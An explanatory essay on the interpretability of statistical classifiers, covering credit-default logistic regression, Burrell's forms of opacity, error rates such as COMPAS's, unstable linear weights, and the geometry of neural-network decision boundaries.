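# Why statistical classifiers resist explanation and why their errors are hard to locate

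## What does a statistical classifier do, and what would explain it?

A statistical classifier takes a description of a case, such as an email, and assigns the case to a class, such as "spam" or "not spam". Other cases might be photographs, tissue samples or people who have applied for a benefit. A computer, not a person, writes the sorting rule, by fitting it to past cases whose classes are already recorded. It then applies the rule to new cases. People who are classified this way, or who are responsible for the classification, tend to ask why a case was classified as it was and, if the result was wrong, where the mistake lies. Both questions are harder to answer than they sound, partly because of how the rule works.

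### A small classifier for credit card debt

James et al. (2023), in the widely used textbook *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, work through a simulated set of 10,000 credit card customers, 333 of whom failed to pay their debt. Three features (measured properties that go into the rule) describe each customer: income, whether the customer is a student, and balance. The data's documentation, ISLP's *Credit Card Default Data*, defines balance as the average amount left on the card after the monthly payment. The label is the class on record, "default" or "no default". James et al. caution that balance predicts default far better here than features do in most real applications.

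The rule multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Income hardly matters: a difference of $10,000 moves the sum about as much as $5 of balance. With income held at $40,000, two features remain, and the sum is

z = −10.749 + 0.00574 × balance − 0.6468 × student,

where "student" is 1 for students and 0 for everyone else. A fixed S-shaped function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns z into a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability of default. A student with a balance of $1,500 gets 0.058. A non-student with the same balance gets 0.105.

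In training, the computer looks for the weights that give the lowest loss, a number that measures how much the scores disagree with the labels. For this model, each customer adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the actual outcome. A defaulter adds about 0.1 if the score was 0.9 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training stops when no change of weights lowers the total, and no step in the calculation refers to why people default.

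The bank needs a threshold to turn a score into a class. At 50%, the rule flags non-students with this income once their balance passes about $1,873, and students once it passes about $1,985. At 20%, the cut-offs fall to about $1,631 and $1,744. Training does not determine which threshold is right. James et al. leave that to knowledge of the business, such as what a default costs.

### Regions and boundaries

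Those cut-offs divide all possible customers into two sets, and every classifier makes a division of this sort. Write x for the list of a case's feature values and s_c(x) for the score of class c. The decision region of class c is the set of all x for which c has the highest score:

R_c = { x : s_c(x) > s_k(x) for every other class k }.

*Decision Potential Surface* (2025), a paper on the boundaries of language models, defines the decision boundary as the points where two classes tie for the highest score. A tie between lower-scoring classes doesn't count. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives an example with four classes in which the first and fourth are equally probable along a line, but the line doesn't separate any classes because the second or third is more probable everywhere on it.

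The same definition works for thresholds other than 50% if the two probabilities are rescaled. With threshold t and default probability p, the rule compares p/t with (1 − p)/(1 − t), which are equal exactly when p = t. The regions also cover every possible input, including combinations far from any training case, so the credit card rule would classify a student with a balance of a million dollars.

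The shape of the regions depends on the type of model, and three types will come up repeatedly. A linear model scores a case by a weighted sum of its features, as above. Its boundary between two classes is flat: a point when there is one feature, a line when there are two, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane, which can't be drawn, when there are more.

A boosted set of decision trees adds up the outputs of many small trees. Each tree is a flow chart of a few yes-or-no questions ("is the balance above $1,800?", "is the customer a student?") that ends in a number, and a person can follow any single tree. Training builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. The final score may be the sum of several hundred numbers.

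A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe this as a repeated composition, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a fixed non-linear function, and passes the result on. Without the non-linear function, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, which is a linear model. Designers choose the number and arrangement of the units, and training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. Starting from some initial weights, the computer works out which small change to each would lower the loss, makes the changes, and repeats. The designers then test the network on cases not used in training, called the test set.

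### Three things that "why?" can ask

Suppose the bank flags a student with a balance of $2,100, and the student asks why. One answer covers only this case. The balance is above $1,985, and the rule would not have flagged the student at $1,900. Another answer gives the whole rule, which here is two cut-offs, one for students and one for everyone else. The student might then ask why students have a separate, higher cut-off. The formula alone doesn't explain this, so we have to look at the training data. Students in the data default more often than others (4.3% against 2.9%), and a model with student status as its only feature gives it a positive weight. But students also carry larger balances, and they default less than other customers with the same balance, so the weight on student status becomes negative once balance is in the model.

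*Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, makes the same distinctions between why one case got its prediction, how the trained model predicts in general, and how the algorithm creates a model from data. Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. An engineer can explain how image networks come to detect edges in their lowest layers without knowing anything about a particular network or why it misread a particular photograph. Stein and Raidl treat training separately, under the name "learning opacity", and observe that it is a problem even for designers who have full access to the process. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats explainable AI as a problem of causality, identifies a further group of questions that examining the classifier will not answer because they are about the world behind the data, such as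 why most successful applicants are male.

With two features, each of the student's questions has a short answer. Molnar doubts that this stays true for long as features are added. He argues that nobody can picture the boundary of a linear model with five features, and that people usually try to understand a model by looking at its parts rather than the whole.

### Burrell's three forms of opacity

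Explanations can be missing for other reasons too, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell sorted in 2016 into three forms of opacity that much later work has adopted. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company or a state keeps the rule to itself. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between machine learning, which adjusts a great many numbers at once to lower a loss, and human reasoning, which uses a few considerations that each mean something. Burrell illustrated this mismatch with a spam filter and a recogniser of handwritten digits.

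Different forms of opacity need different remedies, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) stresses when it applies the sorting to AI governance. A court can order a bank to publish its code, and the bank's critics can hire a statistician to read it. Those two steps would be enough to explain the credit card rule. If the bank had used a neural network with a million weights, the same steps would remove the secrecy and the lack of skill but not the mismatch. The statistician would have every weight and could recompute any score exactly, but still could not explain the decision in a way that a customer could follow or dispute.

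The bank may still be at fault. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that whoever makes the decisions also chooses the algorithm, and so controls the degree of this opacity. The paper adds that the opaque model often performs only slightly better than an explainable one, that useful disclosures are often feasible even for models nobody can explain, and that decision-makers may find it convenient that nobody can question their decisions. It therefore advises against taking claims of inscrutability at face value. This is a good reason to ask why an organisation chose its model, but it doesn't help anyone interpret the model once it is in use.

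### Wrong answers and faults

A misclassification is a case assigned to the wrong class. Statisticians count misclassifications in a confusion matrix, which sets the assigned classes against the true ones. The table shows James et al.'s counts at both thresholds for linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of the model above, with balance and student status as features.

| | Did not default | Defaulted | Total |
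|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 50%:** not flagged | 9,644 | 252 | 9,896 |
| **Threshold 50%:** flagged | 23 | 81 | 104 |
| **Threshold 20%:** not flagged | 9,432 | 138 | 9,570 |
| **Threshold 20%:** flagged | 235 | 195 | 430 |

At a 50% threshold, the rule gets 275 customers wrong, or 2.75%. That is only slightly better than the 3.33% error rate of a rule that never flags anyone, and it still misses 252 of the 333 defaulters.

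People often confuse two rates that describe wrong flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-defaulters whom the rule flags, which is 0.24% (23 of 9,667). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged customers who did not default, which is 22% (23 of 104). At the 20% threshold, the false positive rate is 2.4% (235 of 9,667), but the false discovery rate is 55% (235 of 430). The gap is wide because defaulters are rare, so even a small fraction of the non-defaulters can outnumber the defaulters whom the rule flags.

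The two rates can even differ between groups in opposite directions. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records, and counted a medium or high score as a flag. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had flagged 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those it flagged, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest. Whether COMPAS wrongly flags black defendants more often than white defendants therefore depends on which rate is used.

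A fault is a cause of misclassifications that somebody could change, whether in the code, the data, the labels, the threshold or the way people use the system. In ordinary software, an error almost always indicates a fault; a program that gets one payslip wrong, for example, has a bug. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) notes that this inference fails for classifiers, because they cannot guarantee perfect accuracy and a wrong answer need not indicate a bug. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, defines a machine learning bug by a gap between the existing and the required conditions, and allows that the bug may be in the data, the learning program or the software framework.

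So whether something is a fault depends on what somebody required. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% catches 114 of the missed defaulters but wrongly flags 212 more customers who would have paid. The 50% threshold was a fault if the bank mainly wants to catch defaulters, but the 20% threshold is a fault if the bank wants the fewest errors overall, because it misclassifies 373 customers and flagging nobody would misclassify only 333.

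Some misclassifications have no fault behind them at all. In James et al.'s simplest model, with balance as the only feature, a customer who owes $2,000 has a 58.6% chance of defaulting. Take 1,000 customers with exactly that balance, and suppose the estimate is right: 586 will default and 414 will not. A rule that uses balance alone must put all 1,000 in the same class, because their descriptions are identical. The best it can do is flag everyone and be wrong 414 times. Averaging this smallest possible error over all cases gives the Bayes error, which *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) writes as

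E_x [ 1 − max_c p(c | x) ],

that is, the average over cases x of one minus the probability of the likeliest class. No classifier that uses those features can go lower. In another simulation, with two overlapping bell curves, James et al. could calculate this floor exactly: it was 10.6%, and a model they fitted to 40 cases had an error rate of 11.1%. Almost all of its errors were beyond repair.

Nobody knows the floor outside simulations, but *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) explains that people try to estimate it to separate a model's shortcomings from the difficulty of the task. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends asking several people to label each picture and measuring how far they disagree. This isn't possible for loans, because each customer defaults or pays only once. The floor also depends on the features the bank uses. If the bank learned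 which of the 1,000 customers had just lost their jobs, it could split the group and make fewer mistakes. An error that was unavoidable with one set of features may therefore count as a fault in the choice of features.

All these counts are correct only if the labels are, and labels can be wrong. ProPublica matched COMPAS scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, checked 400 matches at random, and found 3.75% of them mistaken. Its label also records a new arrest, which is not quite the same as a new offence. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a larger problem. ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off incorrectly, which left too many reoffenders in the data. The share who reoffended was 45.1% as published and 36.2% after correction. The correction barely changes the false positive rate, which concerns only people who did not reoffend. But if COMPAS flags the same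 shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders as before, the correction raises the false discovery rate, which is the proportion of flags that are wrong, from 39% to about 48%, with no change to the classifier.

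## Why do a classifier's weights not explain its decisions?

The credit card rule was easy to explain because it needed only two features. Burrell's spam filter is also a linear model, but it has 1,899 features. It makes a good test because anyone with the training emails and the code can read every weight.

### Burrell's spam filter

The filter comes from an exercise in Andrew Ng's online machine learning course. *Spam Classification* (2018), a blog post on the same exercise, describes the steps. A program first simplifies an email's text by replacing every web address with "httpaddr" and every number with "number", and by cutting words down to their stems, so that "discounted" and "discounting" both become "discount". It then marks each of 1,899 common stems with a 1 if the email contains it and a 0 if not, which discards word order. One sample message, about the cost of hosting a website,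 becomes 43 ones and 1,856 zeros.

Training on 4,000 emails gives each stem a weight. To score a new email, the computer adds up the weights of the stems it contains, adds a constant, and calls the email spam if the total is above zero. In the blog post's run, the filter classified 98.9% of 1,000 test emails correctly.

The highest weights in Burrell's filter were 0.50 for "our" and 0.46 for "click". The blog post's run gave those two words almost the same weights, followed by "remov" (0.42), "guarante" (0.38) and "visit" (0.37). These look like advertising words. Lower weights went to "will" (0.27), "pleas" (0.26) and fragments such as "basenumb", which is probably what the clean-up leaves of "base64", a way of encoding attachments.

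The word "Nigeria" had almost no effect on the filter's decisions, though many people associate the country with email scams. Its weight was −0.0019, which points very slightly away from spam and is more than 250 times smaller than the weight of "our". The filter did catch a scam email of the Nigerian type, but when Burrell removed the mention of money and the word "please", it no longer classified the email as spam.

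Those changes mattered because they brought the total from above zero to below it. That fully explains the arithmetic, but other deletions could have had the same effect. Suppose an email has a total of 0.4 and contains "click" (0.47), "price" (0.27) and "please" (0.26). Deleting "click" would get it through, and so would deleting both "price" and "please", though not either one alone. It would be arbitrary to pick one of these words as the reason the email was classified as spam.

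A person who recognised the scam would give a different sort of reason, perhaps that a stranger is promising a fortune in exchange for bank details. The filter's features record only which words occur, not who is offering what to whom. "Please" has a positive weight because, given the weights on the other words, this helped to separate spam from ordinary mail in the training set, not because the word makes an email a scam.

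Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a rule inscrutable if nobody can give a sensible description of it, and nonintuitive if people can't see why it should be what it is. The weight on "our" is easy to state, so the difficulty is mostly that it is nonintuitive. Selbst and Barocas advise examining how a model was developed, as well as the model itself, to learn why its rules are what they are. For "our", that means going back to the 4,000 emails and asking who collected them. They also warn against judging a rule by intuition, since people often value machine learning for finding patterns that intuition misses. A strange weight may be a fault or a real pattern that nobody had noticed.

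### A weight depends on the other features

There is a more basic problem with reading weights one at a time. Suppose two features, A and B, are equal in every training case, as the words "Hong" and "Kong" might be in a collection of emails. A linear model scores each case by w_A × A + w_B × B, and since A = B, this is the same as (w_A + w_B) × A. Every pair of weights with the same sum therefore gives the same scores and the same loss on the training data. Here are three pairs that sum to 1:

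| Weight on A | Weight on B | Score if A = 1, B = 1 | Score if A = 0, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

A reader would conclude from the first row that B doesn't matter, from the second that it matters as much as A, and from the third that it counts against the class. Nothing in the training data favours one reading over another. But the rules give different results for a case that has B but not A, which the last column shows as 0, 0.5 and −2.

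The choice between the rows often depends on a penalty on large weights, which designers add to the loss to make training more stable. Ridge, a common method, adds up the squares of the weights. This gives 1, 0.5 and 13 for the three rows, so the even split has the lowest penalty. The lasso, another common method, adds up the absolute values of the weights. This gives 1, 1 and 5, which rules out the third row but leaves the first two tied. An even split of the weight between A and B may therefore reflect only the formula for the penalty.

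Exact copies are rare, but near-copies such as age and work experience cause the same problem. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from the documentation of the machine learning library scikit-learn, predicts the wages of 534 American workers surveyed in 1985. The model outputs a number instead of a class, but that number is still a weighted sum. Older workers in the data tend to earn more, yet age gets a negative weight and work experience a positive one. When the model is refitted 25 times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the workers, the two signs sometimes swap but stay opposite. With a stronger ridge penalty, both weights become positive and shrink, and the predictions are about as good as before. The lasso drops one of the two features, but its choice of which to drop is unstable.

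People usually read the negative weight on age to mean that an extra year of age lowers the predicted wage if everything else stays the same. But for the first five workers that scikit-learn lists, experience is exactly age minus years of schooling minus six. If that holds for nearly everyone, the data contain hardly any workers who differ in age but have the same schooling and experience, which is the comparison the weight describes.

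Weights are also hard to compare when their features have different units. Union membership has the largest raw weight in the wage model, but it can only change from 0 to 1, while experience ranges over 55 years. If we multiply each weight by how much its feature typically varies, experience counts for roughly ten times as much as union membership.

For the same general reason, the student weight in the credit card model was positive on its own but became negative when balance was added. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a medical example in which vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If the people most at risk are also the most likely to get the vaccine, a model without those features will attribute some of their risk to the vaccine. In each of these examples, the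 weight measures what a feature adds given the other features in the model, so it can change when features are added or removed.

This also limits what Burrell's check on "Nigeria" can establish. The word itself adds almost nothing to the score. But if scams that mention Nigeria also share other words, those words could raise the score instead, acting as proxies for the country. The filter would then be more likely to flag honest emails from Nigeria that use them. To find out, an auditor would need to run the filter on honest emails from Nigeria and count how many it flags.

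### A large weight on an uninformative feature

A feature can get a large weight even when it has no relation to the class. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. Let s be the signal the model should recover and d an unrelated disturbance. The first feature is s + d and the second is d. Subtracting the second from the first gives s, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Because these weights are equal in size, the two features look equally important, although the second contains no information about s.

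*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes how a medical model could give weight to a feature unrelated to the disease it predicts. Suppose the disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure tends to change with age, so a model can use age to adjust each reading for what is normal for that patient. Age then gets a weight even though old and young patients are equally likely to have the disease. That weight can be arbitrarily large. In the paper's two-feature example, the ratio of the useless feature's weight to the useful one's is −c × s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the useful and useless features respectively. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is about −1.01, so the useless feature's weight is slightly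 larger in absolute value.

This matters when people inspect a model for discrimination. A hiring model that puts weight on sex may be using it to predict performance, or to remove differences between men and women from another feature, such as a test score, so that the final score depends less on sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights can be consistent with either use, and that people can distinguish the two only if they know how the data arose. They add that many popular attribution methods, which assign each feature a share of the score, have the same weakness.

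One partial remedy is to measure how each feature covaries with the model's output instead of reading its weight. A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, does this because the model's weights reflect what predicts best, not what each feature contributes on its own. In the example with s and d, the output is s, and the second feature has zero covariance with it, which is the right result for a scientist looking for features related to the signal. But the covariances don't describe how the model works. Anyone who used them as weights would ignore the second feature and leave the disturbance in the score.

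Linear models still have some advantages. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions, such as the smallest number of features that would have to change to alter the class. The paper proves that, on standard assumptions including P ≠ NP, these questions take less computation to answer for linear models and decision trees than for neural networks. So an analyst can get quick, exact answers about a linear spam filter's arithmetic. But in Burrell's test, answers about word counts did not address the question, which was about a scam.

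### When features have no separate weights

In a linear model, "please" adds the same amount to the score of every email that contains it. In many patterns, though, the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, which is called an interaction. Suppose a class applies when exactly one of two features is present, and the four possible combinations are equally common. Half the cases with a given feature belong to the class, and so do half the cases without it, so neither feature is useful alone, even though the two together determine the class completely. No weighted sum of the two features can reproduce this rule, and we can't say how much the first feature counts without knowing the second.

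A designer could add a feature for every pair of words, each with its own weight. With 1,899 words, there are about 1.8 million pairs and about 1.1 billion groups of three. Each weight would still depend on all the others, and the list would be too long for anyone to read.

Burrell's filter is a support vector machine, a type of model that can handle interactions without writing them out. It does this with a kernel, a formula for how similar two cases are. The score becomes

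b + a₁K(x₁, x) + a₂K(x₂, x) + …,

where x is the new email, x₁, x₂ and so on are training emails, K is the kernel, and training sets the numbers a₁, a₂ and b. If K is the square of one plus the number of words two emails share, this gives the same result as a weighted sum over all words and all pairs of words, but the computer never calculates those weights. Other kernels correspond to infinitely many combinations of features, which nobody could list. An auditor who opens such a model finds a number for each training email and none for "Nigeria".

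Dimensionality reduction makes the inputs harder to interpret. To save computation, a designer might replace the 1,899 word features with 50 new ones, each a weighted mixture of all the words. If the classifier is linear, simple algebra converts its 50 weights into one for each word. If it isn't linear, a word may have no fixed weight to recover, and the 50 mixtures have no names. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and observes that heavily engineered features rule this out, however simple the rest of the model is. He also argues that a linear model with enough features can be less transparent than a small neural network.

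### Burrell's digit network

Burrell's other example was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. It passes the brightness of each pixel through a layer of hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, and then scores the ten possible digits. Each hidden unit has one incoming weight per pixel, so these weights can be drawn as a small picture.

A person explaining why a shape is a 9 would probably mention a loop at the top and a stroke down the side. Burrell found no hidden units in a digit-recognition network that matched features like these. The maths education site 3Blue1Brown describes a similar result for a different digit network. Its makers hoped that the first hidden layer would pick out edges, but the pictures showed "strange blobby shapes" instead. Visitors to the site can draw a 3, slowly extend it into an 8, and watch which units change as the prediction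 switches, but the units don't correspond to anything the visitors would call part of an 8.

When Burrell trained the network a second time on the same data, the hidden units came out different. Some such differences are trivial, because swapping two units along with all their connections leaves every score unchanged. Others arise from training, which usually starts from random weights. *On the opacity of deep neural networks* explains that the network's current state determines which examples produce a loss and so change the weights. Even two identical copies will respond to different examples if they get the same data in a different order.

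The spam filter, by contrast, had nearly the same weights in Burrell's run and the blog post's, because the loss for a linear support vector machine has a single lowest point and training moves toward it from any starting weights. An explanation of what the word "our" does in the filter therefore still holds after retraining on the same data, but an explanation of what the seventh hidden unit does in a digit network may not, since many different networks can fit the same data almost equally well.

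### Human recognition is opaque too

People can't say how they recognise a 9 either. They can describe its loop and stroke, but nobody knows whether that description matches what happens in the brain of someone reading the digit. Lipton notes that humans have none of the forms of transparency that researchers look for in models. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that much human decision-making is opaque, and worry that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. Hill rejects their argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, after reducing it to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent.

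The argument is convincing for handwritten digits. Anyone can check the network's answer by looking at the image, and we never ask a postal worker to explain fully how they read a digit, so it would be odd to demand that of the network. The argument is weaker when nobody can check the answer at the time, as with a prediction that a customer will default. In such cases, the second premise looks doubtful even if the first is true, because human decisions might also be less transparent than they should be. If a bank can give better reasons than its loan officers used to give, their opacity doesn't excuse it from doing so.

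The comparison also treats two kinds of explanation as one. When a person calls an email a scam because a stranger wants bank details in exchange for a fortune, that may poorly describe how the person reached the judgment, but it is a reason that others can test. They can check whether the email makes such an offer, argue about whether the offer is suspicious, and hold the person to the same reason when the next such email arrives. Although the filter's weights record exactly how it reached the total, they contain little that people can argue about. The recipient can confirm that the email contains "please", but that gives nobody a reason to think it is a fraud.

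## What shape are the boundaries between classes?

The hidden units of Burrell's digit network didn't match recognizable parts of digits. Another way to study a network is to look at the boundaries between its classes instead of its units, since the boundaries determine how it classifies every case. A linear model has a flat boundary that can be described by one equation. A neural network's boundary can bend, but in many networks it consists of flat pieces joined at their edges.

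### How a network cuts up its inputs

Networks of this type use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum unchanged. Otherwise, the unit is off and outputs 0.

For any input, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the layers reduce to one weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Each pattern therefore defines a region of the input space where the network is a linear model and any boundary is flat. At the edge of the region, a unit switches on or off and a different linear model applies. The scores don't jump there, because the unit's output is 0 when it switches, so a boundary that reaches the edge continues on the other side, usually at a different angle.

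Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. It has two features, x and y, and six ReLUs in two layers of three:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, y), c = max(0, −y)

d = max(0, −a + b − c), e = max(0, b), g = max(0, c)

The output is d − e + g. Since b − c always equals y, unit d computes max(0, y − max(0, x)), and −e + g equals −y. Adding the two gives

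f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)).

We can turn this function into a classifier by answering "yes" whenever f is −1 or lower. That requires both −y and min(0, −x) to be −1 or lower, which happens exactly when x and y are both at least 1. At the point (3, 2), f is −2, so the answer is yes. At (3, 0.5), f is −0.5, so the answer is no.

This rule would be hard to guess from the weights, which are all 1, −1 or 0. No unit compares x or y with 1, and unit d compares y with x, a comparison that does not appear in the rule. The table lists the pieces but omits the line y = 0.

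| Piece | Units that are on | f | Boundary inside the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | b, d, e | 0 | none |
| x > 0, y > x | a, b, d, e | −x | x = 1 |
| x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | a, b, e | −y | y = 1 |
| x > 0, y < 0 | a, c, g | −y | none |
| x ≤ 0, y < 0 | c, g | −y | none |

The boundary runs down the line x = 1 to the point (1, 1), where unit d switches off, and then right along y = 1. One simple rule is therefore split between two of the five pieces.

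The number of pieces depends on how a piece is defined. The table has five. Two more patterns occur only on the line y = 0, and including them makes seven. If neighbouring pieces with the same formula count as one, there are three, for 0, −x and −y. If pieces must also be convex, there are four, because the −y piece has a corner that points inward and has to be split. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use, which give 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 for this network. They trace small errors in earlier papers to confusion between these definitions. The counts of 7 and 5 also depend on how the network is built, so another network that computes the same f could have different counts.

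Larger networks can have enormous numbers of pieces. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that a straight line through the input space crosses at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)… of them, where n₁, n₂, … are the numbers of ReLUs in each layer. With three layers of 100 units, the limit is just over a million. Trained networks usually have far fewer, though counting them exactly is intractable in general. When Qi and colleagues trained small networks on more and more points with random labels, the trained networks had markedly fewer pieces, and in the hardest cases they often failed to form useful boundaries. Because a network's size doesn't reliably predict the boundary it will learn, researchers have to measure trained networks directly.

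### Are the classes scattered or connected?

Early measurements suggested that a network's region for each class is connected, rather than split into small islands around clusters of training images. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and picked pairs of images that it put in the same class. They looked for a path between the two images along which every image also got that class. They found one for all 1,000 pairs in each of three settings, even when one end was random noise that had been changed slightly so that the network put it in the class.

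The region assigned to each class was connected but not convex. A random blend of two images from a class stayed in that class about 80% of the time, while a blend of five or more usually did not.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tested whether straight lines between images of ships stayed inside the ship class. Their network used 200 numbers summarising each picture and told ships from planes with 84% accuracy. Among the test ships it classified correctly, 89% of the lines between pairs stayed inside the class, and chains of such lines joined every pair.

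Neither experiment can rule out disconnected regions in places that nobody sampled. Even a connected region may not match anything a person would recognise, since the regions Fawzi and colleagues explored also contained noise.

### How close is the boundary?

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements so far. The team studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. They compared ordinary and adversarial training in two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70. Adversarial training also shows the network images that have been slightly altered to cause mistakes, along with their correct labels.

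The team chose 100 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class. For each image they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They measured distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's numbers. A distance of 0.25, spread evenly over the image, changes each number by about one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

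The table shows each network's accuracy after images move a given distance in the nearest direction and in the tenth. The ordinary network starts at 95.3% and the adversarially trained one at 90.8%.

| Distance | Ordinary, nearest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarial, nearest | Adversarial, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
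| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

With ordinary training, almost every image has a boundary within 0.25, and most have one that close even in the tenth direction. The distance grows slowly and smoothly as more directions are added. Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the directions and found that the boundary usually stays close between them too. The boundary therefore looks more like a broad wall near the image than like the isolated pockets or sharp spikes of the wrong class that older accounts proposed.

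These distances are upper limits, because a better search might find nearer points. The search also stopped at 50 directions out of 3,072 for lack of computing power, so nobody knows how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. The boundary may not be as close in other tasks. For an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy in the nearest direction fell to 1.8% only at a distance of 2, about eight times as far as for the photographs.

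Adversarial training moved the boundary several times further from the images and made it flatter near them. It also changed which classes lay on the other side, in most cases to a wider mix. The network's design mattered much less. The two designs had similar distances to the boundary after ordinary training. After adversarial training, the larger design had more distant boundaries, but this difference was small compared with the difference between the training methods. Two networks with the same design and fairly similar test accuracy can therefore have very different boundaries.

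### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues had measured curvature too, near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two older networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Overall, it curved away from the image. The curved directions were largely the same from one image to the next, and small changes along them altered the class most easily.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary described the boundaries of their network as far from linear. They estimated the distance from an image to the boundaries by assuming that the network's scores keep changing at the rate measured at the image. For the more distant boundaries, these estimates were too short, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more.

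The two findings are compatible if the curvature is concentrated where the boundary is closest. Paiton and colleagues did find that the boundary curved more within the directions they had searched out than within random ones. But they measured curvature in networks with a smooth substitute for the ReLU. A ReLU network's boundary is flat inside each piece and creased where the pieces meet, so the usual formula for curvature doesn't apply.

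### Why two-dimensional pictures mislead

People often show boundaries as coloured maps. Some of these maps project every image onto a plane, like a shadow on a wall. The projection can put very different images on the same spot, it changes the distances between images, and nobody can recover an image from its spot on the map.

A slice avoids these problems because every point on it is a real input at its true distance. But it shows only two of 3,072 dimensions, and the picture depends on which slice is chosen. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, explain that random directions in a space with this many dimensions are almost always close to right angles with each other. A step in a random direction typically moves an image towards or away from a given flat surface by only about 1/55 of the step's length (55 is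 roughly the square root of 3,072). If the nearest boundary is flat and 0.1 away, a typical random line reaches it after a distance of about 5.5, or never if it leads the other way. A slice in random directions would therefore show the image in the middle of a wide safe area, while a slice that includes the direction to the nearest boundary would show that boundary almost touching the image, even though both slices are accurate.

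A slice can also make a connected class look like separate regions, because the regions may join through dimensions that the slice leaves out. A flat cut across the handle of a mug, for example, shows two separate discs, though the handle is one piece.

### Measuring size and sensitivity instead

Burfitt and colleagues measure the size of the boundary without drawing it. They scatter random points around the training images and calculate the share that lie within a tiny distance of the boundary. For small distances, this share is roughly proportional to the boundary's size in that area. They compare networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them.

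In convolutional networks, a design suited to images, the boundary around the training images was smallest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. In fully connected networks, where every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, the pattern varied between tasks. But halfway between classes, the boundary of the convolutional networks generally grew with more dropout, even while accuracy was still improving, so a smaller boundary doesn't always go with a better classifier.

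We might find boundaries more easily by looking for inputs where small changes have the largest effect on the estimated probability. In the credit card rule, for example, an extra dollar of balance raises the estimated probability of default by 0.14 percentage points when that probability is 50%, but by only 0.05 points when it is 10%.

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove that this works for the probabilities when there are two equally common classes, each spread around its centre in a bell curve of the same width. It fails for the sum z, which is calculated one step before the probabilities. In the credit card rule, z rises by 0.00574 per dollar everywhere, so it is no more sensitive at the boundary than anywhere else.

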